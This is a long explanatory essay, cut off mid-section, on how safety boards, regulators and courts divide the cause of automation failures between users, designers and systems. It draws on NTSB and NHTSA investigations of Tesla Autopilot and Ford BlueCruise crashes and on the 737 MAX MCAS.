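# How investigations of AI failures should divide cause between user, designer and system

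## What does it mean to divide the cause of a failure?

When an automated product fails, investigators have to decide how much of the failure came from the user, the designer and the system. The user is the person operating or supervising the product. The designer is the organisation that decided how the product works, what it permits and how it warns. The system is the product as it behaved in the event, including behaviour that nobody specified. Accident investigators and courts have dealt with this question for decades in aviation, and for about ten years in partly self-driving cars. It now arises for AI models and for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's instructions. The older cases are a useful guide, but the people who decided them used the word "cause" in several ways, and some of their apparent disagreements arose because they were answering different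 questions.

In an invented case, a robot pallet truck runs at night in a warehouse. One supervisor watches it and carries a remote stop button. A colleague kneels in an aisle to pick up a dropped box, and the truck's software does not recognise a kneeling person as an obstacle. The sensors register something odd, so the truck sounds a faint alert, but the ventilation fans drown it out. The supervisor is looking at her phone, and the truck runs over the colleague's foot.

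The usual way to find the causes is the counterfactual test, which asks whether the harm would still have happened if one factor had been different and everything else the same. Lawyers call it the but-for test. If the supervisor had been watching, she would have pressed the button. If the alert had been loud, she would have looked up in time. If the software had recognised the colleague, the truck would have stopped by itself. All three factors are therefore causes, and none makes the others less of a cause, which is one reason why putting percentages on causes is harder than it sounds.

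Many factors pass the test, including the dropped box and the decision to run a night shift. The test doesn't rank them, so an investigator who calls one factor "the" cause has added a judgement, usually about which factor was abnormal or which one somebody should have changed. The answer also depends on how the investigator specifies the alternative. An investigator who asks what would have happened if the alert had been louder must first settle how loud, over how much fan noise, and how quickly a person absorbed in a phone reacts.

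Changing one factor at a time can miss causes. Suppose the stop button had a dead battery. A watchful supervisor would have pressed it in vain, and a louder alert would only have led her to do the same. A fresh battery alone would not have helped either, because she was not looking. An investigator who tested each change separately would therefore blame the software alone, although a loud alert and a fresh battery together would have saved the foot. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. Investigators can avoid this error by testing factors in combination as well as singly, especially when several safeguards failed at once.

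Aviation investigators use a less strict version of the test. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. Its *Annex 13* (2024) defines a contributing factor as one whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. Under this definition, investigators don't have to show that a louder alert would certainly have saved the foot, which suits cases involving warnings and human attention, where certainty is rare.

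### Cause, fault, liability and remedy

A factor can pass the counterfactual test without anyone being at fault. Fault means falling short of a standard of conduct. The colleague who knelt in the aisle did not fall short of one, although kneeling there was a cause of the injury. A person can also be at fault without contributing to the accident. If the supervisor had skipped a training session on how to charge the truck, she would be at fault, but attending it would have made no difference to the accident.

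Legal liability means having to pay or being open to punishment, and it does not always match fault. Many legal systems make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care, and an employer often has to pay for an employee's carelessness. Responsibility for the remedy falls on whoever can make the next accident less likely, who may have done nothing wrong. Here the designer can raise the volume on every truck it has sold, while disciplining this supervisor might protect only one warehouse.

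ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and adds that identifying them does not imply fault or liability. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) doubts that the public reads the word that way. In *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), it argues that journalists often read only the part of a report headed "causes", and that readers then blame the people named there. It wants investigators to write "contributing factors" throughout, and lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators have never used "causes" or have stopped using it.

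The federation has an interest here, since its members are the users whose errors end up under that heading, and it offers no data on how readers interpret the reports. But its proposal has a merit that does not depend on blame. ICAO's definition of a contributing factor contains a test that an investigator can apply, unlike its definition of a cause as something that "led to" the accident.

### Terms from automated driving

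Many of the best-documented cases involve cars with Level 2 automation, on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but by SAE's definition it will fail to recognise some hazards, so the driver must supervise it by watching the road and being ready to take over. One such system is Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night. It published the results in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

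A driver monitoring system uses steering force or a camera to infer whether the driver is attentive, and issues alerts. The inference can be wrong. In the Ford cars, a camera tracked the driver's gaze and head position, and the software counted the driver as distracted after more than five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. A brief glance back restarted the count. The NTSB also found that the equipment did not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight.

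Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of an automated system that usually works. The NTSB has repeatedly found it, along with the closely related problem of overreliance, in crashes involving partial driving automation (Level 2). It is hard to attribute to the driver or the designer alone. The driver fails to monitor the system, but designers can predict that lapse, and a product that works well nearly all the time encourages it.

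Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions but that a designer could reasonably have expected. In US vehicle law the idea goes back to a 1975 appeal decision about truck wheels, which General Motors said had failed because owners overloaded them. The judges held that a vehicle can be defective if it fails under reasonably foreseeable abuse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, applied the principle to automated technology in a bulletin on its enforcement powers. NHTSA (2016) wrote that unreasonable risks from predictable abuse may amount to a safety-related defect. In *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of an inquiry into Tesla cars, the agency wrote that drivers do not always read the manual, so manufacturers have a responsibility to design for the inattentive driver.

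### Two senses of "system"

"System" can mean the pallet truck or the whole arrangement in which the truck ran over a foot, including the night shift, the fans, the training, the purchasing decision, the safety rules and the people who wrote them. Researchers call the whole arrangement a sociotechnical system, so that "system" alone can refer to the product. Without this distinction, a finding that "the system failed" could mean either one, and even the narrower meaning leaves open who could have changed the product.

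In both Ford crashes, the NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, its formal statement of what caused an accident, and then listed contributing factors. In Philadelphia, one contributing factor was the Ford Motor Company's inadequate integration of its speed-limiting feature with its partial automation, which permitted excessive speed in a work zone. This wording identifies an organisation and something it could have done differently. In San Antonio, the corresponding factor was "the inability of the Ford vehicle's partial automation system" to detect and respond to the stationary car, which identifies only the product.

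Who could have changed the inability? The Board's own investigation turned up at least three candidates.

- Ford had chosen to make its adaptive cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it feared that the cars would mistake signs and overpasses for vehicles and brake for nothing. The San Antonio car was travelling at about 74 mph. The owner's manual did not mention the cut-off.
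- Automatic emergency braking is a separate feature, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect any current system combining radar and camera to be confident enough to brake in those conditions. If so, the limit lay with the industry's sensors as much as with Ford.
- No federal performance standard for emergency braking applied to these 2022 cars. NHTSA issued one in 2024, and most new vehicles have until September 2029 to comply. It requires the brakes to activate at speeds like the one in San Antonio.

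For the last of these, the NTSB calculated that the Ford would have hit the stationary car at about 39 mph if full braking had begun 146 feet away. An earlier study of crash data estimated the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. The NTSB still called the benefit speculative, because the standard does not specify how much the brakes must reduce speed above 62 mph. Even so, "inability" covers a design choice, a technical limit and a gap in regulation, each the responsibility of a different party.

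A finding that an AI agent deleted a customer's files has the same form as the San Antonio one. It may be true, and it leaves open whether the developer, the user or the deployer could have prevented the loss. (The deployer is the organisation that put someone else's AI system to work and set its permissions.)

### What each kind of body decides

Safety boards, enforcement agencies and courts can all examine the same accident, but they start from different questions, study different things and need different degrees of certainty.

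| Body | Question | Unit studied | Standard of proof | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board, such as the NTSB | Why did this accident happen, and what would prevent another? | One event, or a few similar ones | No party has a burden of proof; the board judges what is probable | Probable cause, contributing factors, recommendations |
| Enforcement agency, such as NHTSA | Does this product have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk? | A class of products | More than a trivial number of failures, or a known root cause, together with a risk of future harm | A recall, a penalty or a closed inquiry |
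| Civil court | Does this defendant owe this claimant money? | The parties to the suit | More likely than not | Judgment and damages |
| Criminal court | Is this defendant guilty of the offence charged? | The accused | Beyond reasonable doubt | Verdict and sentence |

A safety board works to prevent failures from recurring. For aviation, ICAO makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and requires states to keep it separate from any proceedings to assign blame. It also requires the investigating authority to be independent of the state's aviation authorities. In March 2026, it adopted further changes to keep conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations (ICAO, 2026).

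The NTSB's mandate covers road, rail, sea and pipeline accidents as well. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it establishes the facts, determines one or more probable causes and issues safety recommendations, and its proceedings have no adverse parties. A manufacturer whose product was involved may join the investigation and supply engineers, but may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Other agencies may investigate the same accident, but they have no part in deciding the probable cause.

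The NTSB explains in its guidance for parties to an investigation that its recommendations may address deficiencies with no direct link to the probable cause. In both Ford cases the probable cause was a driver's failure, but the Board addressed its six new recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the US Department of Transportation, and none to drivers. The Board has no power to compel anyone to comply.

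In *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, Congress also barred litigants from using any part of a Board report in a civil action for damages arising from a matter in that report. *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, published on the legal news site Mondaq, describes a case in which a federal court in Washington state excluded both the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it. The other side had argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible, and the Board's regulations do allow litigants to use its investigators' factual reports. A jury may therefore see the data from a crashed car but not the Board's conclusions. The rule gives manufacturers less reason to withhold information from investigators, but it also requires a court to determine the cause for itself.

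NHTSA, as an enforcement agency, has a narrower question and stronger powers. It can order a recall if a class of vehicles has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. To decide whether there is a defect, it looks mostly at past failures. According to NHTSA, a class of vehicles is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, and "significant" means only more than trivial. What counts as significant depends on the failure rate, the rate in comparable products, how much the component matters to safe operation and how severe the harm is. To decide whether the risk is unreasonable, NHTSA considers the crashes and injuries that are likely to follow. If the hazard is grave enough, even a very small expected number makes the risk unreasonable.

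The agency can find a defect without explaining a crash. A bad enough performance record can establish a defect even if the engineering cause is unknown. If the agency does know the cause, it can find a defect in software before the software has failed on the road. Investigators can also explain an accident without finding a defect.

When a manufacturer contests a recall, the government has to prove its case in court. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., described how in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). The government shows that the defect caused more than a trivial number of failures, which creates a presumption that the whole class is defective, and the manufacturer must then rebut it. The manufacturer can also argue in its defence that the failures came from abuse by owners that it could not have foreseen, so the division of cause between user and designer depends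 on whether the abuse was foreseeable.

An inquiry that ends without a recall does not prove that there was no defect. After a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, NHTSA opened an inquiry that covered 43,781 Tesla cars. It identified no defect trend, but stated in the same document that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

Courts decide what particular parties owe or are guilty of. In a civil suit over the pallet truck, the injured colleague would have to show that the designer's product was defective or that someone was careless, and that this caused the injury. Courts decide causation largely by the but-for test, but they usually refuse liability for consequences that were too remote or too hard to foresee. The court may then divide the damages among several defendants.

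A criminal court has less room to divide the cause of a failure, because the prosecutor chooses whom to charge and the court decides only whether that defendant committed that offence. If the prosecutor charges only the supervisor, the jury may properly convict her without anyone in the courtroom having to decide whether the alert was loud enough.

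## Why did two US agencies reach different findings on the same Tesla crash?

The NTSB and NHTSA investigated a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, and published their findings within eight months of each other in 2017. The agencies agreed on most of the facts, but NHTSA identified no defect in the car, while the NTSB found that the car's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance on automation. Their mandates explain only part of the disagreement, because in 2024 NHTSA came close to the NTSB's view of the same product while applying the same law it had applied in 2017.

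### The crash

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a median and ordinary junctions. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's path. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph and went underneath it. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The sky was clear and the road was dry.

The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. His last recorded action, just under two minutes before the impact, was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away.

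Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but it would brake only if the camera and the radar both detected the same target. The camera's software classified vehicles by comparing them with images of the rear ends of vehicles, and Tesla had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road met neither condition.

### NHTSA's case for finding no defect

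NHTSA opened its inquiry in June 2016 and closed it in January 2017. The closing report from its Office of Defects Investigation, *ODI Resume* (2017), contains two main arguments.

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation surveyed a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about emergency braking. None had designed the systems in its products, up to the 2016 models, to respond to crossing traffic. The office also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a target crossing its path. The office concluded that braking for the truck in the Williston crash was beyond the technology's expected capabilities at the time.

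That is a good answer to the question about emergency braking, but it does not address whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, which the car could not respond to.

NHTSA also estimated that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds, and inferred that he had been distracted for an extended period. In a General Motors study of drivers using comparable systems, most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, so NHTSA described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable".

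"Foreseeable" matters legally because of the 1975 decision about overloaded truck wheels, which the office cited. The office also ordered Tesla to disclose which kinds of misuse the company had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and the company had tested and built in safeguards. The office concluded that Tesla's actions appeared to have "addressed the unreasonable risk to safety".

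NHTSA held that manufacturers must design for inattentive drivers, so its decision to clear the car depended on Tesla's safeguards being good enough, not on blaming the driver. Its report gives little evidence that they were. The report describes what happened after Autopilot's first visual alert: a chime after 15 seconds, a stronger chime 10 seconds later, and gradual slowing 5 seconds after that. It gives no figure for how long a driver could keep his hands off the wheel before the first alert, beyond noting that the period varied.

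The office also gave Tesla credit for a software update in September 2016, four months after the crash, that disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver did not respond to alerts. An agency deciding whether to seek a recall can reasonably count improvements that owners already have, but the update does not help explain why the Williston driver failed to react.

### The NTSB's evidence against the design

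The NTSB learned the circumstances of the crash from NHTSA's inquiry and then began its own. It concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's "operational design" had contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

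The Board's evidence of the driver's disengagement came from the car's log. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time it detected force from the driver's hands on the steering wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a visual warning seven times and followed it with the first chime six times, but never sounded the second chime.

The driver had therefore responded to every warning in time. At speeds above 45 mph, this car's software could take one to five minutes to give the first warning. At lower speeds, it would give none except on certain curves. He met Tesla's requirements for the whole trip while keeping his hands on the wheel for about 1% of the time Autopilot was on.

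The 25 seconds are better evidence about the design than about the driver. The NTSB itself argued that steering force is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A driver can also watch the road with no hands on the wheel. The Tesla driver's failure to respond to a truck in plain view is what shows he was inattentive. The NTSB calculated from the slope of the road that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. It could not establish why the Tesla driver did not respond. His phone and one of his laptops were too badly damaged for investigators to rule out that he had been using them.

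The other part of the Board's case was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on "highways and limited-access roads". (Vehicles enter and leave a limited-access road by ramps, so there is no crossing traffic.) Neither of the main roads on this trip had limited access, and one had no central divider. Tesla's software classified roads using satellite positioning and map data, then capped the cruising speed accordingly. The cap was 5 mph above the speed limit on the undivided road and 90 mph on US-27A. Tesla had the information to make Autopilot unavailable on unsuitable roads, but used it only to limit speed.

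Board member Christopher Hart pointed out in a concurring statement that the manual's wording was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway. He also thought very few owners read the manual. The ambiguity weakens the claim that this driver went against Tesla's guidance, at least on US-27A, because a reasonable person could have read the guidance as permission.

### Comparing the two sets of findings

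| Issue | NHTSA, January 2017 | NTSB, September 2017 | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck driver | No finding | Failure to yield was part of the probable cause | Mandate |
| Time available to see the truck | At least 7 seconds | Up to 10.4 seconds | Evidence, with no effect on either conclusion |
| Emergency braking for crossing traffic | Beyond the state of the art | Not designed to detect the truck | No real difference |
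| The car driver | Extended distraction, which was foreseeable | Inattention due to overreliance on automation | Judgement |
| Monitoring and alerts | Described, with credit for a later update | Not an effective way to keep the driver engaged | Evidence used, and judgement |
| Use on unsuitable roads | The driver's responsibility | Permitted by the design, which contributed | Judgement |

NHTSA said nothing about the truck driver because it was deciding whether a class of cars had a defect. Its mandate also helps explain why it gave so much weight to what other manufacturers could do, since its test for a defect includes the performance of comparable products. The NTSB, by contrast, can identify a design as a contributing factor even if the whole industry shares it. Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo also sold cars that monitored drivers by measuring force on the steering wheel,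 and the NTSB addressed its recommendations on monitoring and road restrictions to six manufacturers, including Tesla.

The two agencies relied on different evidence, although both had access to Tesla's data. NHTSA had obtained the company's data logs for this and other Autopilot crashes by subpoena, but its report gives no figure for how long the Williston driver had his hands on the wheel. That figure was the Board's most telling evidence about the alerts.

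The disagreement about roads is almost purely a matter of judgement. Both agencies recorded that Autopilot did not limit its use to certain types of road. NHTSA had even listed such limits among the things designers of Level 2 systems should consider. It then treated the choice of road as the driver's responsibility, while the NTSB treated Tesla's decision to leave that choice to drivers as a contributing factor.

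Could NHTSA have found against the design within its own mandate? The NTSB thought so. In the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), on a later Tesla crash at Mountain View, California, the Board listed three deficiencies in NHTSA's work on Williston:

- NHTSA described the driver monitoring system without evaluating whether it kept drivers engaged.
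- It examined what Tesla had done about misuse during design, but not how much drivers were misusing Autopilot on the road.
- It did not analyse the likely consequences of drivers continuing to use Autopilot in conditions for which Tesla had not designed it.

The NTSB was not a neutral critic, since NHTSA had by then declined to act on some of its recommendations. But the deficiency concerning actual misuse is serious. During the Mountain View investigation, the NTSB asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on. Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had no data analysis of user habits, and that its views came from engineering experience, complaints, incident reviews and similar sources. NHTSA had accepted as sufficient the evaluation of misuse that Tesla made while designing the system. That evaluation was a prediction, and Tesla had not systematically checked it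 against the records its cars were already collecting.

### The 40% fall in the crash rate

NHTSA's 2017 report also included a statistic that appeared to favour Autopilot. The agency used mileage and airbag data from Tesla to calculate that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, its automatic steering feature.

The figure is weak evidence about Autosteer. According to NHTSA's footnotes, it covers all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot. Only about a third of the cars had any mileage before installation, so the "before" and "after" rates come from different mixes of cars. Tesla also updated its emergency braking and other features during the same period. Any of these could explain some of the fall.

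Even a real fall in the crash rate would not have ruled out a defect. A system could prevent many crashes caused by poor steering while causing a smaller number because drivers stop watching the road. The overall rate would fall, but the crashes the system caused might still be numerous and severe enough to justify a recall.

Tesla has used similar averages in its defence. After the NTSB reported on a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, Fortune (2019) quoted a company statement that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". Tesla tells drivers to use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fair comparison would have to use crash rates from the same types of road.

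The NTSB concluded from the Williston crash that nobody could determine the safety effects of these systems without reliable figures for miles driven with them in use. It asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report those miles, along with crashes. By 2024, NHTSA had also become wary of crash rates. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explained that Tesla received data mostly from crashes severe enough to trigger airbags or similar equipment. Only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbag deployment. Some crashes also went unrecorded because the car had no mobile signal or the impact had damaged its antenna.

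### How the NTSB's wording changed

The NTSB investigated three more Tesla crashes between 2018 and 2020, and it did not settle on one way of ranking the design.

In January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City. When that vehicle changed lanes to go around a parked fire truck, Autopilot no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated from 21 to 31 mph. The car hit the fire truck, but no one was injured. The driver had been eating a bagel and drinking coffee. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) included Autopilot's design in the probable cause, along with the driver's inattention and his use of the system against Tesla's guidance.

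The Board did not explain why the design now ranked higher than at Williston. The evidence was similar. Autopilot had detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds in 29 minutes, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. But this time no other driver had broken a traffic rule, and Tesla considered this type of road suitable for Autopilot, which left monitoring as the main issue. In slow traffic on a divided highway, the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning. Tesla had cut this to two minutes by the time of the NTSB's report. The shorter limit would probably have given the driver another warning before the crash, but nobody knows whether he would still have been watching when the fire truck came into view.

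The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 was almost a repeat of Williston. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a semitrailer crossing a divided highway, and the car's driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) again gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. The Board went further than before in its contributing factors, naming Autopilot's design, Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying such limits. IMPO's news report *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* called the criticism of NHTSA an "unusual step".

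Naming Tesla and NHTSA showed what each could have changed, but the evidence supports some factors more than others. The driver turned on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the first hands-off warning was due after about 25 seconds. A United Nations rule in force in Europe requires a warning within 15 seconds, which would also have been too late to prevent the crash. A camera that tracked the driver's eyes might have prevented it.

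The road restriction is a stronger candidate. If Tesla had limited Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic, the driver would have been steering the car himself. But we can conclude that he would then have seen the truck only if we assume that Autopilot was the reason he wasn't looking. The NTSB called overreliance likely, but its only evidence was those 7.7 seconds without detected steering force. The driver's wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot.

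NHTSA's role was even less direct. It had told the NTSB that it did not plan to develop a method of checking for restrictions and would instead act if it identified a defect trend. The NTSB later wrote that a proactive response might have prevented the Delray Beach crash. But a method of checking for restrictions would not alone have compelled Tesla to add them. NHTSA's inaction may have made the crash more likely, which is enough for a contributing factor under ICAO's definition, but it does not clearly pass the but-for test.

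The Mountain View crash took place in March 2018, although the NTSB reported on it last. Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the triangular area between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, had probably been playing a game on his phone. In this case the system had made an active error, and the NTSB put that error first in the probable cause, ahead of the driver's failure to respond. It listed ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

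The Board separately listed what had made the driver's injuries worse. Another crash had wrecked the cushion in front of the barrier 11 days before, and the state had not yet replaced it. The Board concluded that he would most likely have survived with a working cushion, so a highway maintenance crew could have done as much to prevent his death as Tesla or the driver.

Tesla told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where their use is acceptable. It maintained that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive. The NTSB replied that by relying on drivers to be attentive at all times, Tesla had created a system "designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse". Both agreed that Autopilot needed an attentive driver, but they disagreed about whether Tesla could assume that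 attention or had to do more to secure it. Tesla told the Board that its cars in Europe followed the 15-second rule, so it could at least have chosen shorter alert intervals in the United States.

### NHTSA's second look at Autopilot

NHTSA investigated Autopilot again after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles at the roadside. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22002, which eventually covered about two million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary of April 2024, reaches a very different conclusion from the Williston report. It describes a mismatch between Autopilot's "weak driver engagement system" and its "permissive operating capabilities", which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

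The office reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot being off. The remaining 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver, apparently without meaning to, turned off automatic steering by moving the wheel.

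For the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, investigators measured how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

So in 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds. The office also used the cars' logs to examine what drivers did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered less than one second before impact.

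These results differed from those of 2017, when NHTSA found that most Autopilot crashes developed in less than three or four seconds, which made the long distraction at Williston look exceptional. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one included other types of crash, such as those in which another vehicle struck the Tesla. Still, NHTSA had previously seen one fatal crash with a hazard in view for seven seconds, and it now had dozens of crashes with similar or longer times.

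### Why the same observation pointed to the design

One crash the office reviewed happened in July 2023 near Warrenton, Virginia, when a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural road. According to NHTSA, an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid the crash. NHTSA had said much the same about the Williston crash, mainly as evidence that the driver had been distracted, but in 2024 it used the observation as evidence that the product was defective.

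This reversal is reasonable, but only because NHTSA had added other evidence. If an attentive driver could have avoided a crash and the actual driver did nothing, the driver was inattentive, but that doesn't show that the design contributed, since people also hit visible obstacles in cars without automation. A set of crashes also leaves out every driver who looked up in time, so it can't show how common inattention is among Autopilot users.

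The monitoring system's behaviour connected the drivers' inattention to Autopilot's design. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement, so Autopilot had classed people as sufficiently engaged when they were not watching the road. The agency found this pattern in every Tesla model and hardware version, among many drivers who had little in common except the system, which makes it harder to attribute to an unlucky gap between two alerts, as one might with a single driver.

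The Williston driver had also met Tesla's criteria, and the log proving this already existed in 2016. But in 2017 NHTSA had not yet seen the same pattern in repeated crashes, and it was not inclined to ask whether the criteria were adequate.

The office then compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems to see whether a different design was feasible. In the other systems it tested, drivers could adjust the steering by hand, and the automatic steering would pause and then resume. In a Tesla, the wheel resisted, and a driver who overcame the resistance turned automatic steering off. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The design is also relevant to the 111 crashes that followed accidental disengagement. Of the 55 that the office studied most closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering. In 2017, the office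 had dismissed similar confusion about whether Autopilot was on as isolated events.

NHTSA also changed its position on the name "Autopilot". In 2017, it noted foreign regulators' concerns about the name but said the issue was outside the scope of its inquiry. In 2024, it wrote that the name might lead drivers to trust the automation too much, and that competitors generally preferred words such as "assist". Hart had made a similar point about the name in 2017.

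Comparison with competitors helped Tesla in NHTSA's 2017 inquiry, which looked at emergency braking, and counted against it in the 2024 inquiry, which looked at driver engagement. Competitors' systems had also improved. When the Williston driver bought his car, monitoring through steering force was common, but by 2018 Cadillac was selling a system that tracked the driver's head with a camera. An unchanged design can therefore go from ordinary to deficient as better alternatives reach the market.

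NHTSA wrote that it had not relied on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and its competitors, because the companies collected crash reports in such different ways. It judged Tesla an "industry outlier" by its design choices and the circumstances of its crashes. The investigation therefore provides good evidence that Autopilot's controls let inattentive drivers keep using it, but much weaker evidence of how many crashes Tesla drivers would have avoided with a competitor's system. The evidence about the controls is enough for a recall, but an investigator who wanted to say how much of the harm came from the design would also need good evidence of how many crashes were avoidable in this way.

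### The recall and its aftermath

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, and applied it to every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla wrote in the filing that the "prominence and scope" of Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It promised more effective warnings and changes to reduce confusion about whether the system was on. Because Tesla acted before NHTSA ordered a recall, the agency never had to prove its case in court, and no judge ruled on how to distinguish driver misuse from defective design.

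NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had fixed the problem on the same day it closed EA22002. It had identified 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that had received the update, and its preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which opened the inquiry, notes that one part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had therefore let drivers decide whether to use part of the protection against their own inattention.

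## How have aviation investigators divided cause between pilots and automation?

Airline pilots facing a fault usually do a great deal, unlike the drivers in the Tesla crashes, who mostly did nothing before the impact. Because pilots have written procedures to follow and recorders are running, investigators can compare what a crew did with what the manufacturer expected, almost second by second. They have done so for two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, and for the loss of an Air France Airbus in 2009. In all three, sensors gave false readings, the automation reacted to them, and the pilots did not respond as the designers had assumed they would.

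### How one sensor could move the tail

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that it would handle like earlier 737s and pilots would need little retraining. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. To prevent this, MCAS responded to a high angle of attack by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

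The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS took data from only one. A false high reading from that sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, and moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds at a time. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. To keep it from restarting, the pilots had to use a pair of cut-out switches, which also disabled the electric trim and left only a hand wheel to move the stabiliser.

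Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and deal with it using the column, the electric trim and an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. US certification guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

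Boeing also did not evaluate all the other effects a failed sensor would have in the cockpit. A false high reading corrupts the airspeed and altitude shown on one side and sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots would therefore have to deal with MCAS during several other apparent emergencies. Until the first crash, their manuals did not explain that MCAS existed.

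### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that a Florida repair shop had refurbished one of the plane's sensors and miscalibrated it. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revoked the shop's certificate on the day the committee's report came out.

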